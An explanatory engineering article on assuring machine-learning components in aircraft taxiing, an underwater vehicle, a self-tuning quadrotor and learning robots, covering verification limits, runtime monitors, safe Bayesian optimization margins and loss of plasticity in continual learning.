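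### What a proof about a neural network covers

The aircraft would not need a monitor if engineers could prove that the network was safe. Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot do this, because the range usually contains far too many inputs to try.

A toy network with one input and one neuron might compute max(0, 2x − 1). For inputs between 0 and 2, its largest output is 3, at x = 2, so two lines of arithmetic prove the property "the output never exceeds 3" for that range. For larger networks, Goodloe describes tools such as Reluplex and Marabou, which translate the network and the property into constraints and search for an input that breaks the property. If the search proves that no such input exists, the property holds. Other tools use abstract interpretation. They calculate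 a simple region that contains all possible outputs, and the property holds if the whole region satisfies it. This is easier, but the region is larger than the true set of outputs, so the tool may fail to prove a true property.

Suppose retraining changes the toy network's weight from 2 to 2.1. The largest output becomes 3.2, so the property is now false. The original proof is still correct, but only for the old weight. If the engineers had needed the output to stay below 4 instead, the property would have held for any weight up to 2.5, so some proofs allow small changes. Someone still has to check that the new weights are within the allowed range, and retraining a real network may change all of its parameters at once.

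Even for a frozen network, methods for checking its behaviour work well on small examples but become too slow on large ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that methods for checking behaviour around a single input can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing input values. One image in the taxiing system contains 216,000 values.

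The other obstacle is that a proof needs a precise property. The useful property would be that the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is within, say, half a metre of the true position for every image of the runway. But no formula defines which combinations of 216,000 values are images of a runway from 3 m left of the centreline. Engineers can define a narrower property, that small changes to one image never alter the output much. A network could satisfy this for thousands of morning images and still fail when the shadow appears in the afternoon.

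Bensalem and colleagues conclude that makers should aim for statistical guarantees instead. They would estimate the probability that the network fails on a random input, weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. That probability therefore changes if the mix of inputs changes, for example when an airport moves its flights from mornings to afternoons.

Another option is to prove a property of the whole aircraft while assuming that the network's error stays within a bound. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues point out that such an assumption can fail in operation, and the guarantee then no longer holds. They propose monitors that continuously estimate the probability that each assumption still holds, and they combine these estimates into one. Because a broken assumption does not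 always lead to an accident, the combined estimate is meant as a lower bound on the probability that the machine is safe.

### Which safeguards survive retraining

The calculation that put the switching line at 5.2 m used the aircraft's speed and heading, the delay, the brakes and the accuracy of the monitor, but none of the network's parameters. Engineers can therefore retrain the network, or replace it with a different one, without redoing the argument. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a stated aim of the standard is to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the certificate as possible.

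This works only if the argument doesn't depend on how the network steers. The 5.2 m line assumed a heading error of 10 degrees. If a retrained network sometimes swerved to 20 degrees, the aircraft would move about 7.4 m sideways before it stopped, instead of 3.8 m, and intervening at the old line would be much too late. The designers can avoid this by recalculating the line from the measured heading several times a second, allowing for how sharply the aircraft can turn during the delay. They can also use verified software to limit the steering angle.

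Many practical monitors do depend on the network. He and Schumann list 28 conditions that their monitor checks. Some concern only the aircraft, for example that it is on the correct runway, or that it does not point towards the nearby edge for more than about 10 seconds. (That limit suits only slow rolling, since the aircraft in the calculation above would move more than 17 m sideways in 10 seconds.) Other conditions reflect the strengths and weaknesses of particular networks. Their system had two networks, one that performed very well overall but failed if dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, and another that was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in a critical area, it switches from the first network to the second. Retraining could change which areas are critical and which hours of the day are safe, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis,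 in which each simulated run takes about three minutes. Conditions specific to a network improve performance, but the safety argument should rest on the conditions that concern only the aircraft.

### Putting a probability on staying near the centreline

The monitors described so far estimate position. Asaadi and colleagues wanted the aircraft to calculate the level of confidence that a stated property held, which they call an assurance measure. Their main property was that the nose wheel stays within 2 m of the centreline, a figure that came from professional pilots. This property concerns reliability rather than safety, because an aircraft 2 m off the centreline is usually still far from the edge of the runway.

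In earlier work, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), they had measured only how accurate the network's estimates were. But an aircraft can leave the 2 m band even if the network is accurate, for instance because the controller steers too slowly. The later version therefore models the whole system with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that describes how each quantity depends on others and on its own recent past. (Despite the name, it is not a neural network.) The model works as follows:

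1. It divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 m of the centreline.
2. It assigns each strip a probability, using the previous position, the network's previous estimates and the current camera image. A separate learned classifier, made of 280 decision trees, interprets the image.
3. If a detector reports that the image is unlike the training data, the model gives the image less weight and becomes less certain.
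4. It adds up the probabilities of the seven inner strips.
5. It repeats the calculation for six future steps of a third of a second each, which is roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m line.

At one moment in a simulated scenario, the model was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within 2 m. This figure is not interchangeable with the 95% confidence in the warehouse arm's tolerance, which was about the arm's failure rate over a month.

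Asaadi and colleagues and their industrial partners decided to treat the property as violated once the model's estimated probability that the aircraft is outside the band reaches 30%. A lower threshold would be safer but would stop the aircraft more often.

The researchers then compared the model's verdicts with the neural network's in simulated conditions new to both. In the table, a departure is a moment when the aircraft was actually outside the 2 m band, and a false alarm is a warning given when it was actually inside.

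| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Departures the network detected | Network's false alarms | Departures the model detected | Model's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
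| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

In the overcast test at 12:15, the network, which had been trained only on clear weather, missed 99% of the departures and raised no false alarms. It kept estimating that the aircraft was close to the centreline, so the controller had nothing to correct. The model detected nearly all of these departures, but it also raised an alarm at one in five of the moments when nothing was wrong. At 11:45 in clear weather, the model missed a fifth of the departures, which is too many for a device meant to be the last safeguard.

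Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results and leave verification of the model's software to later work. Unlike the GPS monitor, the model could become inaccurate when the neural network is retrained, because the simulation data used to tune its probabilities included the network's estimates, and a retrained network may make different errors. An assurance measure of this kind therefore needs its own acceptance test after each update.

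They also argue that the aircraft can update the probability several times a second, but people should revise the written assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, between missions. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, develop the revision of the assurance case, again with autonomous taxiing as the example. They derive safety indicators from the assurance case, measure them in operation and use the results to revise the estimate of risk.

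### When the monitor or the fallback is the weak point

Cofer himself asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) require engineers to assure the monitor and the fallback to the same level as the function they guard. Together, the two must always keep the system safe or return it to safety. The design gains nothing if meeting these requirements takes as much work as verifying the original function.

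A monitor can check an aircraft's position fairly dependably, because GPS and inertial sensors measure it by simple physical means. Tasks that require perception are much harder to monitor. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check whether an aircraft has left a permitted area but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bird. Obstacles on the runway raise the same difficulty, because a monitor that could reliably detect all of them would be another perception system, and probably another neural network. Asaadi and colleagues treat obstacles as a separate property and leave them out of their analysis.

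A partial solution is to check whether several measurements agree, which is easier than checking whether each one is right. GPS receivers usually pick up more satellites than they need to work out a position, so they can detect a fault when one signal does not fit the rest. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this method to a network that locates features in camera images during landing and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The consistency check can expose one badly placed feature, but it may miss the error if fog or glare shifts all of them in the same direction.

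Some situations have no safe fallback. An aircraft taxiing slowly can usually stop, but stopping is dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, and one late in its take-off run may be going too fast to brake before the runway ends. The coverage rule in ASTM F3269 forbids the learned component to operate where no fallback exists. This is sound, but it may exclude the situations where people wanted its help.

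Designers can sometimes create a fallback by restricting where the machine goes. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project studied a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. If the drone crosses the boundary of its permitted area, its safety monitor terminates the flight so that the drone cannot reach people. Losing the drone is an acceptable fallback over unpopulated land but would not be over a city.

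False alarms are a problem even when the fallback is safe. Suppose a monitor checks the aircraft three times a second during a three-minute run, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. Over 540 checks, the chance of at least one unnecessary halt is about 42%. If the monitor waits for two alarms in a row, the chance drops to about 0.05%, provided the false alarms are independent, but they often won't be, because glare or dirt lasts longer than a third of a second. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the halt by a third of a second. The aircraft in the earlier example moves another 0.58 m sideways in that time, so the switching line has to move inwards by the same amount.

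A related problem is chattering, or repeated switching back and forth. An aircraft near the switching line might slow, recover, speed up and slow again every few seconds. The usual fix is to return control only when the aircraft is well inside the line. He and Schumann tolerate short violations of most of their conditions, limit how often the system may switch between components, and allow for a gradual transition to avoid jolting the aircraft. These measures each improve availability, but the designers have to include the resulting delays in the safety margin.

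### What aviation rules say about learning in operation

In principle, the same design could guard a component that learns during the flight. ASTM F3269 includes an example from Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In his example, an autopilot keeps learning in the air to improve its flying. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance system intervenes, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take over the controls directly. The example illustrates an industry standard and is not an FAA rule.

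European regulators have so far been stricter. In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to an EASA statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and it sets boundaries by "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Under that policy, if Vukas's autopilot counted as safety-related, a good monitor would not be enough to make it acceptable. A frozen taxiing network that its makers retrain on the ground is a different case, because they can examine each version before the aircraft uses it. At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 as part of an approach it described as risk-based and covering the whole life cycle.

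The detailed engineering guidance is late. Through a joint working group, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing guidelines, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they told an FAA technical meeting that they aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development.

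The group is also preparing an analysis of what the guidelines lack for reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to publish it in June 2027. Certification research has a similar emphasis. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence makers need for learned aircraft components deals mainly with networks that engineers train offline and then leave unchanged.

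## An underwater vehicle and a quadrotor that check changes before acting on them

The monitor on the taxiing aircraft intervenes once the aircraft has started to go wrong. A machine can also test a change before making it, and keep its present settings if the change fails. To do this, it has to predict how well it would perform with the new settings. An underwater vehicle can predict this from a model that engineers wrote in advance, and a small quadrotor can use the results of its own earlier flights.

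### Requirements for a vehicle that nobody can contact

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for building software that reconfigures itself and keeps its own assurance case up to date. The main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures an ocean property such as salinity or temperature. Operators cannot contact it during a mission, so it has to deal with faults alone. The researchers simulated the vehicle using a software platform designed for real unmanned marine vehicles.

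The vehicle has three sensors that all measure the same property. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its own speed, and it has to meet four requirements:

- **Throughput:** it takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 m it travels.
- **Energy:** the sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 m.
- **Cost:** if several configurations meet the first two requirements, it uses the one with the lowest cost. In the main example, the cost is the energy in joules plus 200 divided by the speed in metres per second.
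- **Failsafe:** if it does not find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it stops.

### From a sensor fault to a new configuration

The software runs in a loop of four steps, which engineers call a MAPE loop:

1. **Monitor:** it reads how often each sensor delivers measurements and decides whether the rate has changed enough to matter.
2. **Analyse:** it enters the new rates into a model of the sensors, checks every configuration against the requirements and picks the cheapest that passes.
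3. **Plan:** it lists the steps in order, first switching on any extra sensors, then switching off those it no longer needs, then changing speed.
4. **Execute:** it carries out the plan.

The model describes each sensor as a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with random jumps between them at known average rates. A working sensor takes measurements at a certain rate. Each measurement uses a fixed amount of energy, and its probability of being accurate depends on the vehicle's speed. The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use while the vehicle travels 10 m. It computes these averages from the model, whereas a simulation would estimate them from many random runs.

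In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. At that speed it covers 10 m in 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements, of which 20 must be accurate. Sensor 3 then slowed to one measurement a second, which cut the total to about 18 per 10 m. The vehicle would fall short of the required 20 even if every measurement was accurate, and Calinescu and colleagues calculated that only 13 would be.

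The software checked 147 configurations, covering seven combinations of active sensors at each of 21 speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. It then switched sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, and increased the vehicle's speed to 3.2 m/s. Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second but uses more energy for each. With sensors 1 and 2, the vehicle takes about 28 measurements per 10 m and uses about 77 joules on them, which leaves enough energy for the 11 joules needed to switch sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off.

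The vehicle sped up in response to the fault because a faster vehicle spends less time on each 10 m and so uses less sensor energy. Higher speed also directly lowers the value of the cost formula. The best speed for any given set of sensors is therefore the highest one that still yields 20 accurate measurements. When sensors 2 and 3 both degraded later in the test, the vehicle used sensor 1 alone and slowed to 2.1 m/s. From time to time it briefly switched the other two on to check whether they had recovered.

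### How the checking time grows

Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, or under 10 milliseconds each, which fits within the 2-second limit. But the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Each extra sensor roughly doubles the number of combinations, so a vehicle with six sensors and the same 21 speeds would have 1,323 configurations. The model also grows, because it has to cover every combination of the sensors' states. Each sensor's chain has seven states, so three sensors have up to 343 combined states and six have up to about 118,000.

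Even at 10 milliseconds each, checking 1,323 configurations would take 13 seconds, and the failsafe would stop the vehicle long before then. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work on a variant of the vehicle, some of the same researchers stored recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance, which made the average response more than ten times faster in many scenarios.

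Before deployment, the researchers used a second model checker, UPPAAL, to prove that the loop never gets stuck and always selects zero speed if the analysis takes longer than 2 seconds. A slow check therefore makes the vehicle less available, but does not leave it running with an unchecked configuration. Verifying each general property took less than 12 minutes. The vehicle runs the verified model directly, so no programmer has to translate it into code and risk introducing errors.

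### An assurance case with blanks to fill in

When the vehicle starts its mission, its assurance case is deliberately incomplete. It contains the proof about the stop and the evidence that the control software works, but not the evidence for throughput, energy and cost, because nobody knows yet which configurations the vehicle will need. After each reconfiguration, the software fills in the missing parts with the current settings and PRISM's results. It keeps the earlier versions, so an auditor can later find out why the vehicle was using a particular configuration at a particular time.

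An operator supervising a machine can also use the updated case to approve a major change. When Calinescu and colleagues were writing, UK aviation rules let unmanned aircraft of up to 20 kg adapt functions such as power management and collision avoidance, provided they stayed under supervision and within the operator's sight.

### When the model is wrong about the sea

All this evidence concerns the model, and ENTRUST assumes that the vehicle carries out its commands and that the requirements are right. The monitor in this example receives only the sensors' measurement rates. Suppose algae grow over sensors 1 and 2, and the sensors keep measuring at their usual rates but only half their measurements are accurate. The vehicle would get about 14 accurate measurements per 10 m. The model would still predict at least 20, so the assurance case would contain recent, detailed evidence that the vehicle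 was meeting its target when it was not.

The throughput check also uses an average, since PRISM checks whether the expected number of accurate measurements per 10 m stretch is at least 20. The actual number varies between stretches. If measurements arrive at random, as the model assumes, a configuration that averages exactly 20 falls short on nearly half of them. To reach 20 on 95% of stretches, it would have to average about 28. The method could handle this stricter requirement, but somebody would have to notice that it differs from requiring an average of 20.

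Calinescu and colleagues also ran 30 experiments each with three, four, five and six sensors, using randomly chosen energy figures and cost weights. The software always found a suitable configuration if one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle. This is good evidence that the software makes the right choice given its model, but it cannot show that the model would match a real vehicle in the ocean.

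### A quadrotor that tunes its own controller

For some machines, nobody can write a good model. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor whose manufacturer keeps the workings of its built-in controller secret. They added a position controller and let an algorithm choose its two gains by flying the drone.

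In each trial, the drone had 5 seconds to move to a point 1 m away, while overhead cameras tracked it. It lost points for being away from the target, for moving and tilting, and for large control commands. A trial counted as safe if the drone scored at least a set minimum, because an unstable drone scores much worse than a stable one. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some certain to cause a crash.

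The algorithm was a modified version of SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried setting from the trials so far, and gives each prediction a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings that the drone has already flown and large far from them. The drone may try a setting only if

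predicted score − β × standard deviation ≥ safety limit

where β (beta) sets the size of the safety margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a β of 2 and a safety limit of 0. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Prediction minus margin | May the drone try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near the starting gains | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Yes |
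| B, far from the starting gains | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.10 | No |
| C, between the two | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Yes |

An ordinary optimiser would fly B first, because B has the highest predicted score and might turn out even better. SafeOpt excludes B for now. It chooses C over A because C is more uncertain, so the drone learns more from flying it. Suppose C scores 0.35, better than expected. The prediction for B might then rise to 0.65 and its standard deviation fall to 0.25. Subtracting the margin now leaves B with a score of 0.15, so the drone may try it. In this way, the region of permitted settings grows from a starting point that engineers already know to be safe.

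The real drone started with a stable but poor controller. It first tested a few gains close to the starting ones, then spread its trials more widely, and finally concentrated on the best region. None of its 30 trials scored below the safety limit, and it ended with a controller that made the move quickly and smoothly. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a standard optimiser would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

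### How large the margin has to be

With a β of 2, a setting that only just passes the test has a 2.3% chance of scoring below the limit, even if the statistical model is exactly right. Thirty such settings would give about a 50% chance of at least one violation, if the chances were independent. Most settings will pass by a wider margin, but a guarantee has to cover the whole series of trials.

The theory behind SafeOpt therefore calls for a β large enough that the true scores stay within the margins for every setting and every trial at once, with a probability such as 99%. The safety proof in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) depends on this condition. A valid β can be calculated as follows:

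β = B + a term for measurement noise

The noise term depends on the data so far and on the confidence the engineer wants. B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the performance function, which links each setting to its true score. The norm measures how large and irregular the function is. A function with a single smooth bump of height 1 can have a norm of 1. A function with a hundred such bumps, far enough apart not to overlap, has a norm of about 10, although it never rises above 1. An engineer therefore has to know how irregular the function is before measuring it in order to calculate the margin.

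Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that SafeOpt had not met this condition in practice. As far as they knew, every implementation used a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, instead of the calculated β, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run.

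In the table, a run counts as unsafe if the algorithm tried at least one setting below the safety limit. Final performance is 0% at the safety limit and 100% at the best possible score.

| How SafeOpt set its margin | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Calculated, B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
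| Calculated, B correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Calculated, B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The calculated margins were supposed to keep the risk of a violation below 1% on any function. When B was too low, the risk on the worst function was more than 13%. The algorithm was safe when B was too high, but it usually could not find any new setting it was allowed to try. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out a reliable B from the information engineers normally have.

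Berkenkamp and colleagues had a partial answer to this objection. They acknowledged that their assumptions might not describe the drone perfectly, but thought engineers could usually choose cautious ones, for example by assuming that a small change in the gains can greatly change the score. Fiedler and colleagues reply that nobody can tell which value of B is cautious for a real machine, and that engineers cannot find a good margin by trial and error if even one violation is unacceptable. How much this matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A constant of 2 may be good enough if a crash only breaks a propeller, but it would be hard to defend for a medical device that stimulates a patient's brain, another use of SafeOpt.

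The simulations do not show that the drone came close to crashing, because they used artificial test functions with only one adjustable setting and did not include the drone's variant of SafeOpt. The drone's clean record is also weak evidence of safety, since even on the worst simulated function, about 71% of runs with a β of 2 had no violations.

### Margins that engineers can justify

The first repair Fiedler and colleagues propose is to calculate β properly, as in the last three rows of the table. This restores the guarantee but still requires B.

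Their second repair, called LoSBO, replaces B with two limits that engineers understand better. One is the largest possible measurement error, E. The other is the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the steepest rate at which the score can change as the setting changes. A new setting at a distance d from one the machine has already tried is safe if

measured score − E − L × d ≥ safety limit

Suppose a setting's measured score is 0.50, the measurement error is at most 0.05, the score changes by at most 4 per unit of gain, and the lowest allowed score is 0. The true score is then at least 0.45, and it cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.45 ÷ 4, or about 0.11, so the machine may try any setting within that distance. The guarantee holds if the bounds on the error and the rate of change are correct.

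LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to pick the most useful of the safe settings, but a bad prediction can only waste a trial. Engineers can therefore adjust the predictions freely. Similarly, they can retrain the taxiing network without changing a monitor's boundary that depends only on the aircraft. In the simulations, LoSBO had no safety violations, almost always managed to start optimizing, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than any of the SafeOpt versions.

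However, the researchers calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, which an engineer can't do with a real machine because the true function is unknown. If the real slope in the example were 6 instead of 4, a setting 0.11 away could score about −0.2. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether it is reliable. LoSBO is an improvement mainly because people can argue sensibly about L. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in the simulations.

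SafeOpt and LoSBO also need a fixed grid of settings, which soon becomes too large as the number of gains increases. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches without a grid.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give statistical guarantees for their estimate and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They tested it in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. Such proofs still need some assumption about the function, because no finite number of trials can rule out a narrow dip between the points tested. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continued work on the problem.

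The basic versions of SafeOpt and LoSBO also assume that the performance function stays the same. If someone attaches a heavier camera to the drone, the scores from earlier flights may no longer apply, and a previously safe setting may be unsafe.

### Robots that learn from their own deployment

A modern robot's policy has far too many parameters for either approach. The underwater vehicle could check all 147 of its configurations, and the quadrotor could score 10,000 combinations of gains, but nobody can list every version of a large neural network. Developers usually have to train a new version and then run it, in simulation or on a robot, to find out how good it is.

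ROBO-COP checks each new policy before adopting it. A second model, the orchestrator, decides when to call the policy, how to word its instructions, and when to use a scripted skill instead. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* warns that updating only the policy creates a mismatch with an orchestrator tuned to the policy's old behaviour. Testing the policy by itself could miss this mismatch, so the two need to be tested together.

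ROBO-COP accepts a new policy only if it performs better at the skills its training targeted. In held-out trials of three tasks on physical robots, the system's success rate rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The gain is substantial, but a robot that fails half the time is far from any useful tolerance. The reported acceptance rule also concerns skill rather than safety, so a trial could count as a success even if the robot knocked over a glass while putting a cup on a shelf. Preventing such accidents requires a separate limit on collisions, force or speed, like the collision check that Amazon's Robin arms apply to every pick.

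*Learning from Fleet Experience* sets task success as the objective for its fleet of 96 robots, which improve without new expert demonstrations or corrections. The reinforcement learning in *Learning While Deploying* uses sparse rewards, so the robot gets little feedback on individual movements. If the reward depends only on whether the robot finishes the task, careful and reckless successes earn the same reward.

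One advantage of a fleet is that it can gather evidence quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. If 96 robots ran the same policy on the same task, they could complete these trials in about three attempts each. But if the robots run different versions as they learn, successes with one version are not direct evidence about another. The developers would have to record which version produced each result and keep a version fixed long enough to test it.

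Some developers use a learned model to reduce practice on real robots. *VLAW* (2026) trains a policy together with a world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. Data from real runs improves the world model, which then helps to train the policy. The paper reports that the world model is highly accurate on the tasks that supplied its data, but the evaluation covers only five categories of task. As with the underwater vehicle, a good result in the model is useful only where the model matches the world, so a policy that did well in the world model on a task outside those categories would still need testing on a real robot.

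## Experiments on networks that are trained without end

An acceptance test like ROBO-COP's helps only while training keeps producing better versions. A neural network that has trained for a long time can lose old skills or become worse at learning new ones, even with sound hardware and good data.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network learns new ones. In one experiment from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. After learning all five pairs, it classified 19% of the images correctly, about what it would score if it knew only the last two digits. A network that learned all ten digits together scored 98%.

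Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, gave a network images of digits with random labels, which it could only memorise, and repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. The network memorised the first set perfectly, but after 50 sets it did no better than guessing. Forgetting cannot explain this result, because the network did not need to remember the old labels.

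A frozen model has neither problem, although it is still exposed to drift in its environment.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on loss of plasticity. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes and 700 images per class. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as stop signs and school buses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. Before each new pair, they reset the final layer and kept the other weights. The tasks did not become harder over time, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning.

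The researchers did 30 runs with different sequences of tasks. With conventional training, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about 6 million updates to its weights, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% to 77%, so the error rate roughly doubled. Larger or smaller training steps changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

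Another experiment more closely resembled how a manufacturer updates a product. An 18-layer network started with five classes of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old images too, so forgetting was not the issue. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same images. The continually trained network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Tests that stopped at 40 classes would therefore have wrongly favoured continued training.

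### A walking robot on changing ground

The researchers also trained a simulated robot, an "ant" with eight motorised joints, to walk forwards as quickly and efficiently as possible. Every 2 million time steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The ant learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Over 100 runs, the ant walked well until the first change in friction and then did worse and worse. The default settings of Adam, the routine that determines the size of each weight update, partly caused this decline. With better settings the ant earned much more reward, but its performance still declined after the first two friction changes.

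In another 30 runs, the friction stayed constant. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to both kinds of damage, since the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it. They note that experiments of this type usually stop at 3 million steps, so a test of the usual length would have ended when the ant was near its best.

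### Changes inside the network

Three things changed inside the networks as they lost plasticity. The researchers studied these changes most closely in a network that learned 800 tasks, each made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way.

- **Inactive units:** a unit in this network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If it outputs zero for every image, training cannot adjust its incoming weights, and engineers call it dead. Up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks.
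- **Growing weights:** the average size of the weights rose steadily. Large weights can make the network's error very sensitive to some changes and barely sensitive to others. Training steps small enough for the sensitive directions then make slow progress in the rest.
- **Less varied representations:** many units came to provide nearly the same information. The researchers measured this by the effective rank of a layer, which is exp(−Σ p ln p), where each p is the share of one independent pattern in the layer's output. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a share of 97% and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

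These are correlations, but attempts to repair the networks give some evidence about causes. L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, reduced the loss of plasticity but did not stop it, and units kept dying. Shrink and Perturb adds random noise to the weights as well, which can revive dead units, and it almost eliminated the loss of plasticity. However, it left the network with a lower effective rank than conventional training did, so low rank cannot be the whole explanation. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, barely affected any of the three measures but made the loss of plasticity worse, so something else must also contribute.

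### Resetting the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which adds a small step to conventional training:

1. The algorithm multiplies the size of each unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A running average of this product is the unit's utility.
2. It exempts units that it has reset recently, because they have had no time to become useful.
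3. At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the remaining unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights totalling 2 contributes 1. A unit with the same outgoing weights and an output of 0.01 contributes 0.02, so the algorithm would reset it first. The reset unit has no effect on the network's output until training changes its weights. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

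Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and performed best over 5,000 pairs of ImageNet classes. Its final accuracy on those pairs was only slightly higher than a fresh network's, but it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the images, while a fresh network needed about 125. With a small penalty on large weights, the method also kept the ant walking, although the results were sensitive to how often it reset units.

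The algorithm does not prevent forgetting, because a unit's utility depends only on current data. In a driving network, the units that matter on snow could have low utility by the end of the summer, and the algorithm might reset them.

A maker who has kept the old data can avoid both problems by training a new network on the old and new data together. This could be affordable for a model like Robin's, but for a large language model each retraining may cost millions of dollars.

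### Confining weights to intervals

In the adaptive flight controllers, parameter projection kept each parameter inside a range that the designer chose. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* uses a similar restriction to limit forgetting, but it learns the ranges during training. The method, InterContiNet, first trains the network normally on a task. It then puts an interval around every weight and calculates the worst accuracy that any combination of weights within these intervals could produce. It shrinks the intervals until this worst case is good enough. While the network learns later tasks, its weights must stay inside these intervals.

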